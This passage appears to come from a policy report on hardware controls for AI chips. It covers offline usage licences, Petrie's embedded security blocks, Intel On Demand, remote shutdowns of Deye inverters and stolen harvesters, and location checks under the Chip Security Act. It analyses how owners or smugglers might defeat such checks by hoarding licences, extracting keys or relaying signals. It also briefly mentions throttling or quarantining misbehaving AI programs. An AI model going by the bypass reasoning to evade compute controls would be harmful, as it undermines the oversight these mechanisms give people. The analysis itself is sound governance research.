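| 100% | 30 days |
| 40% | 75 days |
| 10% | 300 days |

If a licence allows a set number of operations, an owner who expects to be refused a renewal can ration those that remain, which makes it harder for the authoriser to stop the chip by a certain date. Petrie prefers counting clock cycles because they track the time a chip is in use more closely. The clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, although some chips slow it down when idle.

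An owner could also save up licences. Three unused 30-day licences would keep a chip running at full speed for 90 days after the authoriser stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only when the chip provides signed proof that it has used the old ones.

With a single 30-day licence per chip, 10,000 chips at 40% use would do about 10^25 operations before the licences expired. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than that pose a systemic risk. An authoriser who discovered a dangerous training run just after renewing the licences might therefore be too late to stop it. Shorter licences would reduce this risk but would cause more accidental shutdowns.

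In RAND's version, an expired chip keeps running at 1% of its normal performance, whereas Petrie's design stops it completely. At 1%, a 30-day training run would take more than eight years, but a lawful owner would have some chance to save work if a renewal failed to arrive. A country with a million expired chips would still have the equivalent of 10,000 working ones, which is fewer than the tens of thousands typically used to train an advanced model but enough to run existing models for many people.

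### The estimate of under a year

Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a chipmaker could build a trial version of the firmware in three months and a more robust one in six, and have it in use within a year. A version built into the hardware would take two to four years. Petrie thought the firmware would probably be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to distinguish mining from other work, while offline licensing only has to turn the whole chip on or off.

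More than two years later, no maker has announced such firmware, and Ansari's April 2026 review found no working prototype. This suggests that makers saw little reason to develop it. It does not show that Petrie misjudged the engineering, since no maker is publicly known to have tried.

A maker could load the firmware onto new chips at the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it where they can. Where they can't, the maker could make installation a condition of the warranty, or the government could make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases. The chip could then produce a signed report proving that the owner had installed the update.

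These incentives would work on a company that wants more chips, much as BIS's threat to withhold future exports works on a data centre in Malaysia. They would work less well on a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and buys under other names. An update would therefore reach the most law-abiding owners first and might never reach chips that have already been smuggled.

### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold processors with features that customers could unlock by licence. Its On Demand programme, originally called Software Defined Silicon, covered the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors. These contained extra circuits for jobs such as compressing data and balancing work between processor cores, but some stayed off until the customer paid. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* explains that customers could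 pay once to unlock a feature permanently or pay according to use.

The system had much of what offline licensing would need. Intel's documentation describes a unique number for each processor, a meter that records how long features are used, and a way for the processor to supply signed evidence of its licences and meter readings. According to the computer maker Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs*, customers loaded a key that had to match the processor's number, then turned the power off and on to activate the feature.

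Intel appears to have abandoned On Demand. It archived the programme's public code repository on 10 November 2025, as TechSpot reports, and removed most of the related documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that its newer "Granite Rapids" processors do not include the system. Customers had complained about paying for a processor and then paying again to use circuits already inside it. (Ansari, following RAND, was still describing On Demand as commercially viable in April 2026.)

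On Demand is good evidence that a maker can put a licence check and a meter into a mass-produced processor, but much weaker evidence that the check would withstand a determined owner. Customers who never bought an On Demand licence still had a working processor, so bypassing the check would have gained them only optional extras. The owner of an AI chip whose licence had expired would have a stronger incentive, because bypassing the check would restore the whole chip.

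The programme's failure is also weak evidence of how AI chip buyers would react. Xeon customers could buy other server processors without paying to unlock features. A buyer in a country under export controls might accept a licensed chip because it could not get an advanced chip otherwise.

### Cost, lost sales and mistrust

Castro argues that these mechanisms could impose considerable costs on American chipmakers, make their products less competitive and raise the price of computing worldwide, but gives no figures. The direct cost of Petrie's design looks modest because it uses circuits that some chips already have, and owners could automate most of the reporting and renewal.

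Lost sales are a more serious concern. A licence check adds nothing that customers want, so those with a choice would probably buy a chip without one. Petrie replies that makers might gain customers they could not otherwise sell to under export controls. CNAS likewise argued in December 2024 that offline licensing could keep sales open to countries with a high risk of smuggling, which might otherwise face stricter controls.

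Chipmakers now have less to gain from adding a licence check to chips sold to China. When RAND and CNAS made their proposals, a maker might have hoped that the check would reopen a market closed to its best chips. Since January 2026, Nvidia has been able to apply to sell the H200 there without such a check. Adding one now would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei.

Castro's most persuasive argument is that remote shutdown would create mistrust. American officials have worried that China could remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. They can hardly expect other governments, even close allies, to welcome American power to shut down their computers remotely. Castro expects users in the United States to be uneasy too, and Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches.

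CNAS replies that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and that it does not advocate one. The first claim is true in the narrow sense that the authoriser cannot stop a chip partway through a licence and the owner can see how much of the licence remains. But if the authoriser refuses the next licence, the chip stops when the current one expires. If licences last only a few days, the owner is not much better off than under a shutdown command.

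CNAS also distinguishes well-designed mechanisms from the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in way for officials to read private data. Offline licensing needs no such access, because a renewal request can contain little more than a device number, without revealing what the owner is computing. This addresses buyers' concerns about spying, but not about being cut off.

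To address that fear, CNAS suggests that issuing a licence could require several governments and companies to agree. The number that must sign determines how many would have to refuse to shut down the chips. With nine authorisers, one refusal is enough if all nine must sign each licence. If six must sign, four would have to refuse, and if only one must sign, all nine would have to refuse.

Petrie mentions a two-thirds requirement, or six of the nine, as protection against stolen keys, because a thief with one key could not issue licences. A buyer worried about an American shutdown would want as few required signatures as possible, while a government worried about theft or diversion would want the number to be high.

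## Off-switches built throughout the chip

Petrie's firmware design puts the licence check in one place, so an owner who defeats that check regains full use of the chip. In September 2025 Petrie proposed building thousands of copies of the check into the chip's circuits instead. Each copy, or "security block", controls a small operation the chip needs, and stops that operation if it has not recently received a valid usage licence.

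An attacker has to get past thousands of separate circuits without damaging the chip, whereas attackers in computer security usually have to succeed only once. Petrie aims to prevent people from unlocking chips in large numbers (10,000 or more), a more modest goal than making every chip impossible to unlock. The main opponent in the paper is a secret private project with about a billion dollars and expert staff. A government working openly, which might also have helped design or make the chips, would be harder to stop.

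All of this is only a design. No chip on sale is known to contain such blocks, and nobody can add them to chips already sold, because they are built into the silicon.

### What a security block does

One of Petrie's examples is a switch that routes data inside the chip, sending a packet left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without a licence, the switch stops and the circuits beyond it get no data. Other blocks might control addition. Designers can choose which operations to control, so they can put the blocks where they interfere least with the chip's timing.

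Each block keeps a counter, the usage allowance, which follows four rules:

1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. A valid licence raises it by a set amount.
3. Each operation the block performs lowers it by one.
4. At zero, the block halts the operation it controls.

If a licence added 10^15 operations, a switch that handled a packet on every clock cycle of an H100 would use them up in about six days. A switch that was busy a tenth of the time would take two months. Blocks in the same chip would therefore run out at different times, and the owner would need to renew the licence before the busiest blocks ran out.

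Because the allowance starts at zero, a block needs no permanent record of used licences, which the firmware version had little room to store. The owner also cannot outlast a refusal by saving licences on a disk, since a restart wipes out the chip's allowance. An owner could still build up a large allowance on a chip that stays switched on, so the authoriser would have to avoid signing licences faster than the chip used them.

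### Why the licence expires

Petrie calls the block a "deadman's switch", like the handle a train driver must hold to keep the train moving. It needs no "off" signal, which might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026), from a group at Princeton University, propose a gentler control that depends on a signal. They object that shutting down a whole chip also stops harmless work on it, so they would slow the chip by restricting its memory system. In simulations of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, a calculation typical of writing an answer ran 80% slower when the delay in one layer of memory was increased eightfold. The longer delay made almost no difference to a calculation typical of reading the question, so they would slow that kind of calculation by shrinking the same layer of memory.

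This would suit a data centre whose operator wants to rein in a misbehaving AI model, but it looks much weaker against an unwilling owner. The slowdown has to be triggered by either a detector on the chip or a signed message from outside. No such detector exists yet, and Ma and Forzani accept that an opponent may try to block the message. An owner whose chips lost 80% of their speed could also make up the loss by using five times as many.

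### A random number for each licence

As in one version of the firmware design, each licence is tied to a new random number so that an owner cannot reuse it. To renew its licence, each block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, who signs a separate licence for each. Each block checks that its licence contains its current nonce and that the signature matches the authoriser's public key, then raises its allowance. The blocks store only the public key, so the chip holds no secret worth extracting.

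The scheme fails if the numbers repeat. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. To estimate the chance that a new number matches one the authoriser has already signed, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10^12 past licences

The paper gives this total as 36 × 10^12, which is ten times too high. The chance of a match is therefore about 10^-26 instead of the stated 10^-25, which doesn't change the conclusion. The paper's total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, a figure it uses elsewhere, so the error may be in the inputs. Even if all billion blocks drew a new number every second for five years, the chance of a single match would be about one in 600 million.

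A faulty or rigged random number generator is a bigger worry than a chance repeat, because a block that drew from a small set of numbers would soon reuse one. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. Some blocks could instead count their licences with one-way fuses, without using a generator. Daily renewal over five years would take about 2,000 fuses per block.

### How much room the blocks take up

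Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact version with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that is 36,000 transistors, which the paper rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then need 4 × 10^8 transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The paper moves between 1,000 and 10,000 blocks per chip, and the choice affects more than the area:

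| | 1,000 blocks per chip | 10,000 blocks per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 40 million | 400 million |
| Share of an H100's transistors | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Random numbers sent out per renewal | 16 kilobytes | 160 kilobytes |
| Licences for a million chips over five years | 3.65 × 10^12 | 3.65 × 10^13 |
| Chance that a new number repeats an old one | about 10^-26 | about 10^-25 |

The silicon for the off-switches is cheap. Chip designers already buy many ready-made circuits, so adding another is routine, though Petrie concedes that thousands of off-switches could complicate the layout.

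The outgoing data may bother customers more. Petrie puts it at roughly 10 kilobytes per chip and expects concern about leaks, especially at data centres that keep their machines off outside networks. With 10,000 chips of 10,000 blocks each, every renewal would send out 1.6 gigabytes of random numbers. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so the owner could not tell by inspection whether a rigged chip was hiding something in them. At two renewals a day, a terabyte of stolen model weights could be leaked in about ten months. An owner would need good evidence about how the blocks were designed and made, and Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to compare them with it.

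### When thousands of checks are better than one

Suppose an attacker could disable any one block without damage 99.9% of the time, a rate chosen only for illustration. An attack that required disabling every block would then work on 37% of chips with 1,000 blocks, but on only about one in 22,000 chips with 10,000 blocks.

That calculation treats each attempt as independent. But a mistake in the block's design would be present in every copy, so someone who found it might get past the ten-thousandth block as easily as the first. Petrie proposes mixing several designs in each chip to address this. Some would use signatures that a future quantum computer should not be able to forge. Others would compare parts of a long secret that the authoriser also holds, without using cryptography. Blocks of that last type require a secret to be stored on the chip, which the main design avoids.

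It is also unclear how many blocks an attacker must defeat. Petrie says every block in one place and the majority in another. Large chips can work with some parts switched off, and makers routinely sell them that way to avoid wasting chips with small defects. A few thousand blocks would protect very little if they were in parts the chip can do without. The paper proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path a calculation could take.

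According to Ansari, the design benefits from redundancy but is exposed because its blocks are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary around them. The main alternative puts one supervising processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This is easier to protect physically, but everything then depends on that processor, and nobody has worked out how much it would slow the chip. Ansari leans towards the enclosed processor for checking compliance with international agreements.

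Redundancy also multiplies accidental faults. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of halting by mistake in a given month (also an invented figure), a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a 1% chance, and a data centre with 10,000 such chips would lose about 100 of them every month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that with any such mechanism, false alarms that are rare on one chip can become a serious nuisance in a cluster of thousands. Petrie expects the usual methods of testing chip circuits to keep faults under control, which is reasonable for design errors, but the blocks would have to be very reliable.

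### Lost keys, stolen keys and broken links

The firmware version can survive the loss of the authoriser's private key, because the maker can issue new firmware with a new public key. The embedded blocks have the public key wired in at the factory. Petrie chose this so that nobody could load the wrong key later, by accident or on purpose, but it also means the maker cannot switch to a new key if the private key is lost. If every copy of the private key disappeared, each chip would stop when its allowance ran out or its owner restarted it, and would never work again. With a million chips at $25,000 each, the loss would be $25 billion. A few key stores might be an easier target than hundreds of data centres for someone who wanted to do that kind of damage.

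A thief who copied the key could sign unlimited licences, making the off-switch useless for every chip that used that key. The authoriser might not notice for some time, because chips running on forged licences send it no requests, just like retired chips.

Petrie recommends encrypted backups of the keys in several places, guarded buildings, and hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. Different batches of chips could use different keys, so that one theft would unlock only one batch. Backups protect against loss but give a thief more places to try. Requiring several independent key-holders to sign each licence helps against both loss and theft, and would also let states share control. If each licence needed signatures from six of nine keys, the authorisers could lose three keys and keep issuing licences, but if they lost four and had no backups, the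 chips would stop permanently.

The authoriser could not keep these keys in a vault, because it would need them constantly. The firmware version needed about eight signatures a second for 20 million chips renewing monthly. At the paper's rate of two licences per block per day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need about 230,000 signatures a second. The authoriser would have to put signing keys in many externally connected machines, the hardest kind to guard. Designers could probably reduce the load by letting one signature cover all the numbers from a chip, and longer licences would reduce it further.

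Longer licences also give an owner more time to restore a broken connection, but they do not help after a power cut, because the allowance restarts at zero. A storm that cut both the electricity and the network could leave a data centre unable to run its chips, even if they were undamaged and it had a working generator. The owner would then depend on the paper's emergency channels, which are satellite links and hand-carried storage devices. A hospital or power company that would rely on the chips would want to see these channels tested before buying the chips.

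### Prototypes and tests in 2026

In April 2026 Ansari classed embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Nine days later Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, said the institute "has prototyped these capabilities itself", meaning hardware that can contain an AI model or stop it from running. His statement, *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), gives no design, test or result. Petrie was working at the institute in 2025, so the prototype may be linked to the embedded blocks, but it could equally have been firmware on an existing chip. His claim is weak evidence until the institute publishes something others can examine.

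Petrie has taken the idea further with Peter Drotos in a 2026 code repository called "Security Block Architecture", which Ma and Forzani cite. Code for a circuit is useful because engineers can simulate it and look for mistakes, but it doesn't show how the blocks would behave on a finished chip when someone is trying to defeat them.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), the year's most relevant experiment, tested a related design, and only in simulation. It proposes that a chip receive a short "execution lease" each time it passes a location check. An earlier scheme by others permanently erased a key on the chip after one failed check. Because radio delays vary, an honest chip would fail about one check in 1,000 by chance. Over 1,000 simulated checks for each of 20 honest chips, erasing the key would have permanently disabled 11 chips. With leases, none stopped for longer than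 one check.

The result for the permanent lock is close to what simple arithmetic gives. If each check has a one in 1,000 chance of failure, a chip has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks. This is a good argument for the kind of expiry Petrie proposes, which a new licence can reverse. The result doesn't cover tampering, because Rajaraman and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the chip's package.

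Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, still describes chips that need authorisation to run as a proposal. Headlines can make the industry seem further along. The "kill switch" in Lacsina (2026), *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, is Nvidia's Sentry, which quarantines misbehaving AI programs and does not disable chips that Nvidia has sold.

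### The wait for new hardware

No chipmaker has announced that it is starting work on chips with built-in controls. If leading chipmakers had begun in December 2026, CNAS's estimates imply that the first such chips would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and become common enough to matter between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Rapid growth might shorten the second part of the wait. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, and every new chip from a certain date had the blocks, older chips would make up 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two. That would require all makers to switch at once, including Huawei, which has no reason to build in an American off-switch. Older designs also stay on sale for years. Nvidia, for example, is still seeking Chinese buyers for the H200, whose processor dates from 2022.

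Chips without off-switches would be a shrinking share of the total, but there could still be a great many of them. At that growth rate, the world stock would rise from about 20 million H100-equivalents to about 120 million in the 18 months before the first chip with security blocks went on sale. None of those would need a licence from the new system, and one in a thousand of them would be 120,000 chips, enough to train an advanced model. Buyers who didn't want an off-switch would also have plenty of warning, and could stock up on the last chips without one.

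The embedded design would require major changes to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Petrie co-wrote, rates such approaches as less promising because they could take several years to reach production, and considers those that work on existing chips especially valuable. Embedded blocks should be much harder to defeat than firmware, which is available sooner, but they would arrive too late for any danger that appears in the next few years. A government that wanted them in the 2030s would have to persuade chipmakers to start designing them now, before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

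## Inverters and tractors that makers switched off after sale

There is no public case of a maker disabling an AI chip, but companies have disabled other expensive equipment remotely. In November 2024 solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a Ukrainian dealer and reportedly could not start it. The Deye case is closer to an export control, because the shutdown appears to have enforced a limit on where the goods could be sold.

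An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. Many connect to the internet so that the maker can monitor them and update their firmware. A house with no other supply loses power if its inverter stops.

### The Deye shutdown

*Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, an article on the German technology blog Borncity, says that Deye inverters began to stop working on 15 November 2024. A photograph of one screen shows a message that the unit was not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or Britain, and lists a contact for each country. Owners also reported dead inverters in Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica.

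Deye gave a much milder account to the German news site heise online, which published it in *Photovoltaics*. Deye said that "a few inverters" had displayed a message and that all of them were in the United States. The owners' reports contradict the claim about location.

Nobody outside Deye seems to know how many inverters stopped. Reuters could not determine the number, but three people familiar with the matter told it that the inverters "were disabled from China", according to its May 2025 article, reposted as *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025). Reports from at least four countries suggest that more than a handful stopped, but there is no sign that this affected a power grid.

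One owner wrote in a comment on Borncity that a property in Costa Rica had no power, running water or hot meals for 16 days, until Deye supplied a code that restarted the inverter. The owner then found different firmware on the device and needed Deye's help again to update it. The comment is unverified, but it is consistent with Deye's advice that affected owners should contact their seller or Deye to get the unit approved.

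Owners who had already paid for a working inverter had to ask for permission to use it or buy another. Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-made inverters under its own brand, offered affected households replacements at a reduced price until the end of December 2024. It is unclear how many accepted, or how many others got a code.

### A sales agreement enforced on the buyer

Sol-Ark had held the exclusive right to sell these inverters in the United States since 2018, according to a solar blog that Borncity cites. Other companies sold Deye-brand units there anyway, and Sol-Ark went to court to defend its rights. Dealers call these "grey market" goods, meaning genuine products sold outside the maker's authorised channels.

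Deye gave heise online a different reason for the shutdown. It said its contracts bar distributors from selling inverters in the United States without certification to American safety standards, and that it had built in a check to prevent unsafe use. The safety concern may have been genuine, but American standards cannot explain why an inverter stopped in Costa Rica. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, noted that messages on the inverters referred to exclusivity agreements. EG4 had an interest in embarrassing its rivals, but Deye would have had no need to mention exclusivity if safety had been the only issue.

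Sol-Ark denied having any control over what Deye did, so the decision seems to have been Deye's, even though it protected an American company's territory and harmed American homeowners. The published accounts contain no evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

Deye's contracts bound its distributors, but the shutdown also hurt people who hadn't signed them. Some may not have known that anything was wrong with their purchase. In an electricians' forum thread, *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, one contributor described buyers who thought they had bought Sol-Ark units from American distributors but had apparently received counterfeits.

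American export law punishes the reseller, but the diverted chips keep running. Deye's check instead disabled the inverters, and the reseller kept the sale price unless the customer got a refund. A government that remotely shut down smuggled chips would likewise hurt whoever held them last, including anyone who had bought them second-hand in good faith.

### How the check worked

Deye denied having controlled the inverters remotely, saying that they regularly check whether they are authorised and that the message appears automatically if the check fails. The denial is hard to accept except in a narrow sense, because someone at Deye had to decide which units counted as authorised. The timing also suggests that Deye changed something in mid-November. If the same check had been running all along, inverters that had worked for months would have had no reason to start failing around the same date.

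Borncity understood from Sol-Ark's statement that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the mechanism behaved like shutdown by command, because an owner could avoid it by staying offline.

Sol-Ark's inverters contain Deye hardware and software, but Sol-Ark manages them through a separate platform. Borncity at first suggested that Deye could bypass that platform, then added a correction that no Sol-Ark units had stopped and that there was no sign Deye could stop them. Sol-Ark probably could stop any that were online. Different companies, one in China and one in the United States, may therefore control nearly identical inverters on neighbouring roofs.

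Outsiders might also have been able to use these channels. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the computer security company Bitdefender, describes flaws in the management platforms run by Deye and another company, Solarman. Bitdefender estimated that 195 gigawatts of solar capacity were at risk, a fifth of the world's solar output.

### What regulators did about inverters

Governments were already worried about Chinese inverters before Deye's stopped working, so the new rules respond to more than that case, but the shutdown gave critics a real example. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, cited it in its November 2025 report on China, according to the Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say* (2025). In that report, *Power Surge* (2025), the commission warned that China could withhold energy equipment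 and that Chinese components already in the grid made it easier to attack.

Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed people, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Utilities usually put a firewall between an inverter and its maker, and a hidden radio could bypass it. But the two people did not name any manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and the Department of Energy said that such functions "may not have malicious intent". Nothing connects these devices to the Deye shutdown, which needed only an ordinary internet connection.

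The strongest American measure came on 28 July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made inverters to its "Covered List" of security risks. Many electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can sell them in the United States, and the FCC refuses approval to equipment on the list. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quoted a finding by national security agencies that weaknesses in the inverters could let foreign firms "turn off the inverters".

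According to Martin (2026), in *Foreign Inverter Ban*, the ban does not cover models that the FCC has already authorised, and nobody has to remove an installed inverter. Makers can apply for conditional approval of new models and can keep sending software updates to older ones. Owners need these updates for security, but an update could also change how the device behaves. Like a ban on chip sales, the inverter ban does little about equipment already in use.

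On 20 August the FCC (2026) narrowed the ban to inverters that work alongside the public grid and can communicate remotely, whether by cable or wirelessly. It dropped off-grid inverters on the advice of the Department of War (the Pentagon), which considered the risk from them "limited to local impacts". That makes sense if the aim is to prevent blackouts, but it doesn't protect an off-grid household if the maker switches off its inverter.

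Lithuanian lawmakers voted in November 2024 to stop Chinese companies from connecting remotely to any wind, solar or battery site larger than 100 kilowatts, and an industry group has asked the rest of the European Union to do the same, according to PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*. Such a law would protect owners from a remote shutdown command, but not from equipment that shuts down when its authorization expires.

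The European Commission has instead restricted its funding, with guidance from April 2026 that bars EU-funded projects from using inverters from "high-risk" countries, including China. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) gives the start dates as November 2026 for grid-connected projects and April 2027 for off-grid ones. Investors and the renewables industry asked for more time, but in September the Commission was keeping to its 1 November deadline, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft from the same month that would target individual suppliers instead of whole countries.

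Europe's existing inverters are the larger problem. Chinese makers supplied the inverters for more than 200 of the 338 gigawatts of solar power installed in Europe by the end of 2024. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption. The secretary general of a European manufacturers' association told the German broadcaster DW that the figure was roughly 10 gigawatts. Even the higher figure is under 5% of the Chinese-supplied total. DW also reports that there is no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

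Nick Myers, who led an inquiry for Arizona's utility regulator, told The Washington Post that the issue was a "nothingburger" because the state's utilities used few or none of the inverters in question. Replacing the inverters nationwide would be difficult. Patrick Miller, a security specialist who testified to the congressional commission, said there was nowhere else to buy so much equipment, and wanted officials to inspect and certify Chinese inverters instead.

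### Harvesters taken from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN story republished by CTV News, reports that over several weeks that spring, troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere farm equipment dealer. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and their satellite positioning equipment tracked them to the village of Zakhan Yurt. The people who had taken the harvesters found them locked when they tried to start them.

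CNN's only source for this was an unnamed contact in Melitopol. Väderstad, a Swedish company that made part of the stolen equipment, gave the claim some support. According to DW, it commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that someone had locked the machines remotely. But Väderstad may only have been repeating what the dealer told it, and neither account comes from anyone who tried to start a harvester in Chechnya.

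It is also uncertain who sent the lock command. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits Agrotek, though its article is based on CNN's, and John Deere's role is unclear. If Agrotek sent it, the lawful owner was disabling its own stolen property, as people do with stolen phones. The case would then show that remote locking can work in wartime, but it would be poor evidence of how a maker would use that power over its customers.

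The locked machines still had some value. CNN's contact said that the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the protection, and that they could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts. Some experts told DW that hacking the software was possible. American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions. Those copies may not have defeated the anti-theft lock, but they show that people outside the company could alter its software.

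No lawful owner is reported to have suffered from the lock, since Agrotek had already lost the machines. Insurers recommend satellite tracking for farm machinery, and many makers include software that can disable a stolen vehicle. John Deere's software licence stops owners and independent mechanics from modifying its machines, and several lawsuits accuse the company of monopolising repair work. A victory for the farmers would not necessarily remove the remote lock. Some critics worry that the company could disable a vehicle for any reason.

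### How far this applies to AI chips

Homeowners need their inverters online to monitor them, and a harvester has to transmit its position for the dealer to find it. A check like Deye's would probably not stop chips in an AI data centre that is not connected to outside networks.

Data centres also have experts on hand and much more to gain from a successful bypass. The whole haul from Melitopol was worth about $5 million, while an order of 10,000 AI chips is worth $250 million, and a method that unlocked one chip through a software flaw would probably unlock the rest. A company with that much at stake could afford a laboratory and a year of work. The people who had the harvesters in Chechnya apparently failed to start them at first, but that is very weak evidence of how such a company would do.

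Remote shutdown suits AI chips better than harvesters in one respect, because a locked chip is harder to sell for parts. A locked harvester's engine, tyres and hydraulics fit other harvesters. An AI chip's memory and logic die are joined in one package and are hard to reuse separately, so a thief who could not unlock the chip would have little to sell beyond the server's ordinary parts.

The Deye case is most useful as a warning about mistakes and delays. The check reportedly stopped inverters as far away as Panama, perhaps because Deye had misidentified where they belonged, and the owner in Costa Rica waited 16 days for a code. If chips have a five-year working life, 16 idle days would waste just under 1% of it. On that $250 million order, the loss would be about $2.2 million, not counting any harm to the data centre's customers. A large operator would no doubt get an answer sooner than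 a homeowner did. But the usage licences Petrie suggests might last only several days, so an operator wrongly refused one would have to get the error corrected within that time to keep its chips running.

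## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

Deye's inverters seem to have stopped because their maker thought they were in the wrong country. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make companies check whether AI chips sold abroad have ended up in a forbidden country such as China, but it would not require them to shut those chips down.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS currently has "no reliable way" to know where chips go after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

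### Timing a signed reply

A server can work out the greatest possible distance to a chip by timing its answer:

1. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature with the chip's public key.

The random number keeps the owner from preparing a reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another computer closer to the server.

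Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five travelling each way, so the chip is no farther away than:

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually much shorter. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. If signing takes one millisecond, the chip appears up to 100 km farther away than it is. An owner can add delay on purpose, but that can only make the chip seem farther away.

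Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which is faster than light travels through fibre, so a smuggler with a chain of radio relays could in principle make a chip seem closer than it is. On a cautious estimate, a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds could therefore be up to 1,500 km away.

Even that is often precise enough. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Singapore, is more than 1,900 km away. A server in Singapore could therefore rule out China for any chip that answered within 12 milliseconds, and a chip in a data centre across the strait in Malaysia should easily meet that limit. Ruling out China is harder in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the border, because a chip would have to answer a server there in under a millisecond.

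*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that using timing to locate chips is much less precise than satellite positioning (GPS) but harder to fake. It also concluded that a software-only version is feasible and relatively cheap.

### What a timing check can miss

A quick reply can clear a chip of suspicion. A slow or missing reply does not prove smuggling, because the network may have failed or the data centre may keep its machines disconnected from outside networks.

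False alarms could burden BIS, whose resources are "extremely constrained", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If a million exported chips were each checked once a day and one check in 1,000 failed by chance, someone would have to investigate 1,000 failures a day. Repeating each failed check would cut that to about one a day if the failures were independent, but a broken cable could make every chip in a data centre fail both checks.

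The check also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could load it onto an ordinary computer near the server and have that computer respond in place of a chip thousands of kilometres away. Petrie's main design for usage licences avoids this weakness because its chips store only a public key. A location check still needs a private key on the chip, because the chip has to prove its identity.

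A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A timing check would give the same result in either case. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing deals with that problem separately.

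### From a short deadline to a longer one

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export and to make exporters report credible information that a chip had been diverted.

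In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act with longer deadlines. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares this version with the original and suspects that the deadlines were lengthened because of pressure from the chip industry. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered on 28 June, would add a further revision to the annual defence bill.

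| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within a year | Within a year |
| Reports to BIS about suspected diversion | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory within a year | Commerce may require them |
| Review of stronger measures | Within a year | Within two years | Within two years |
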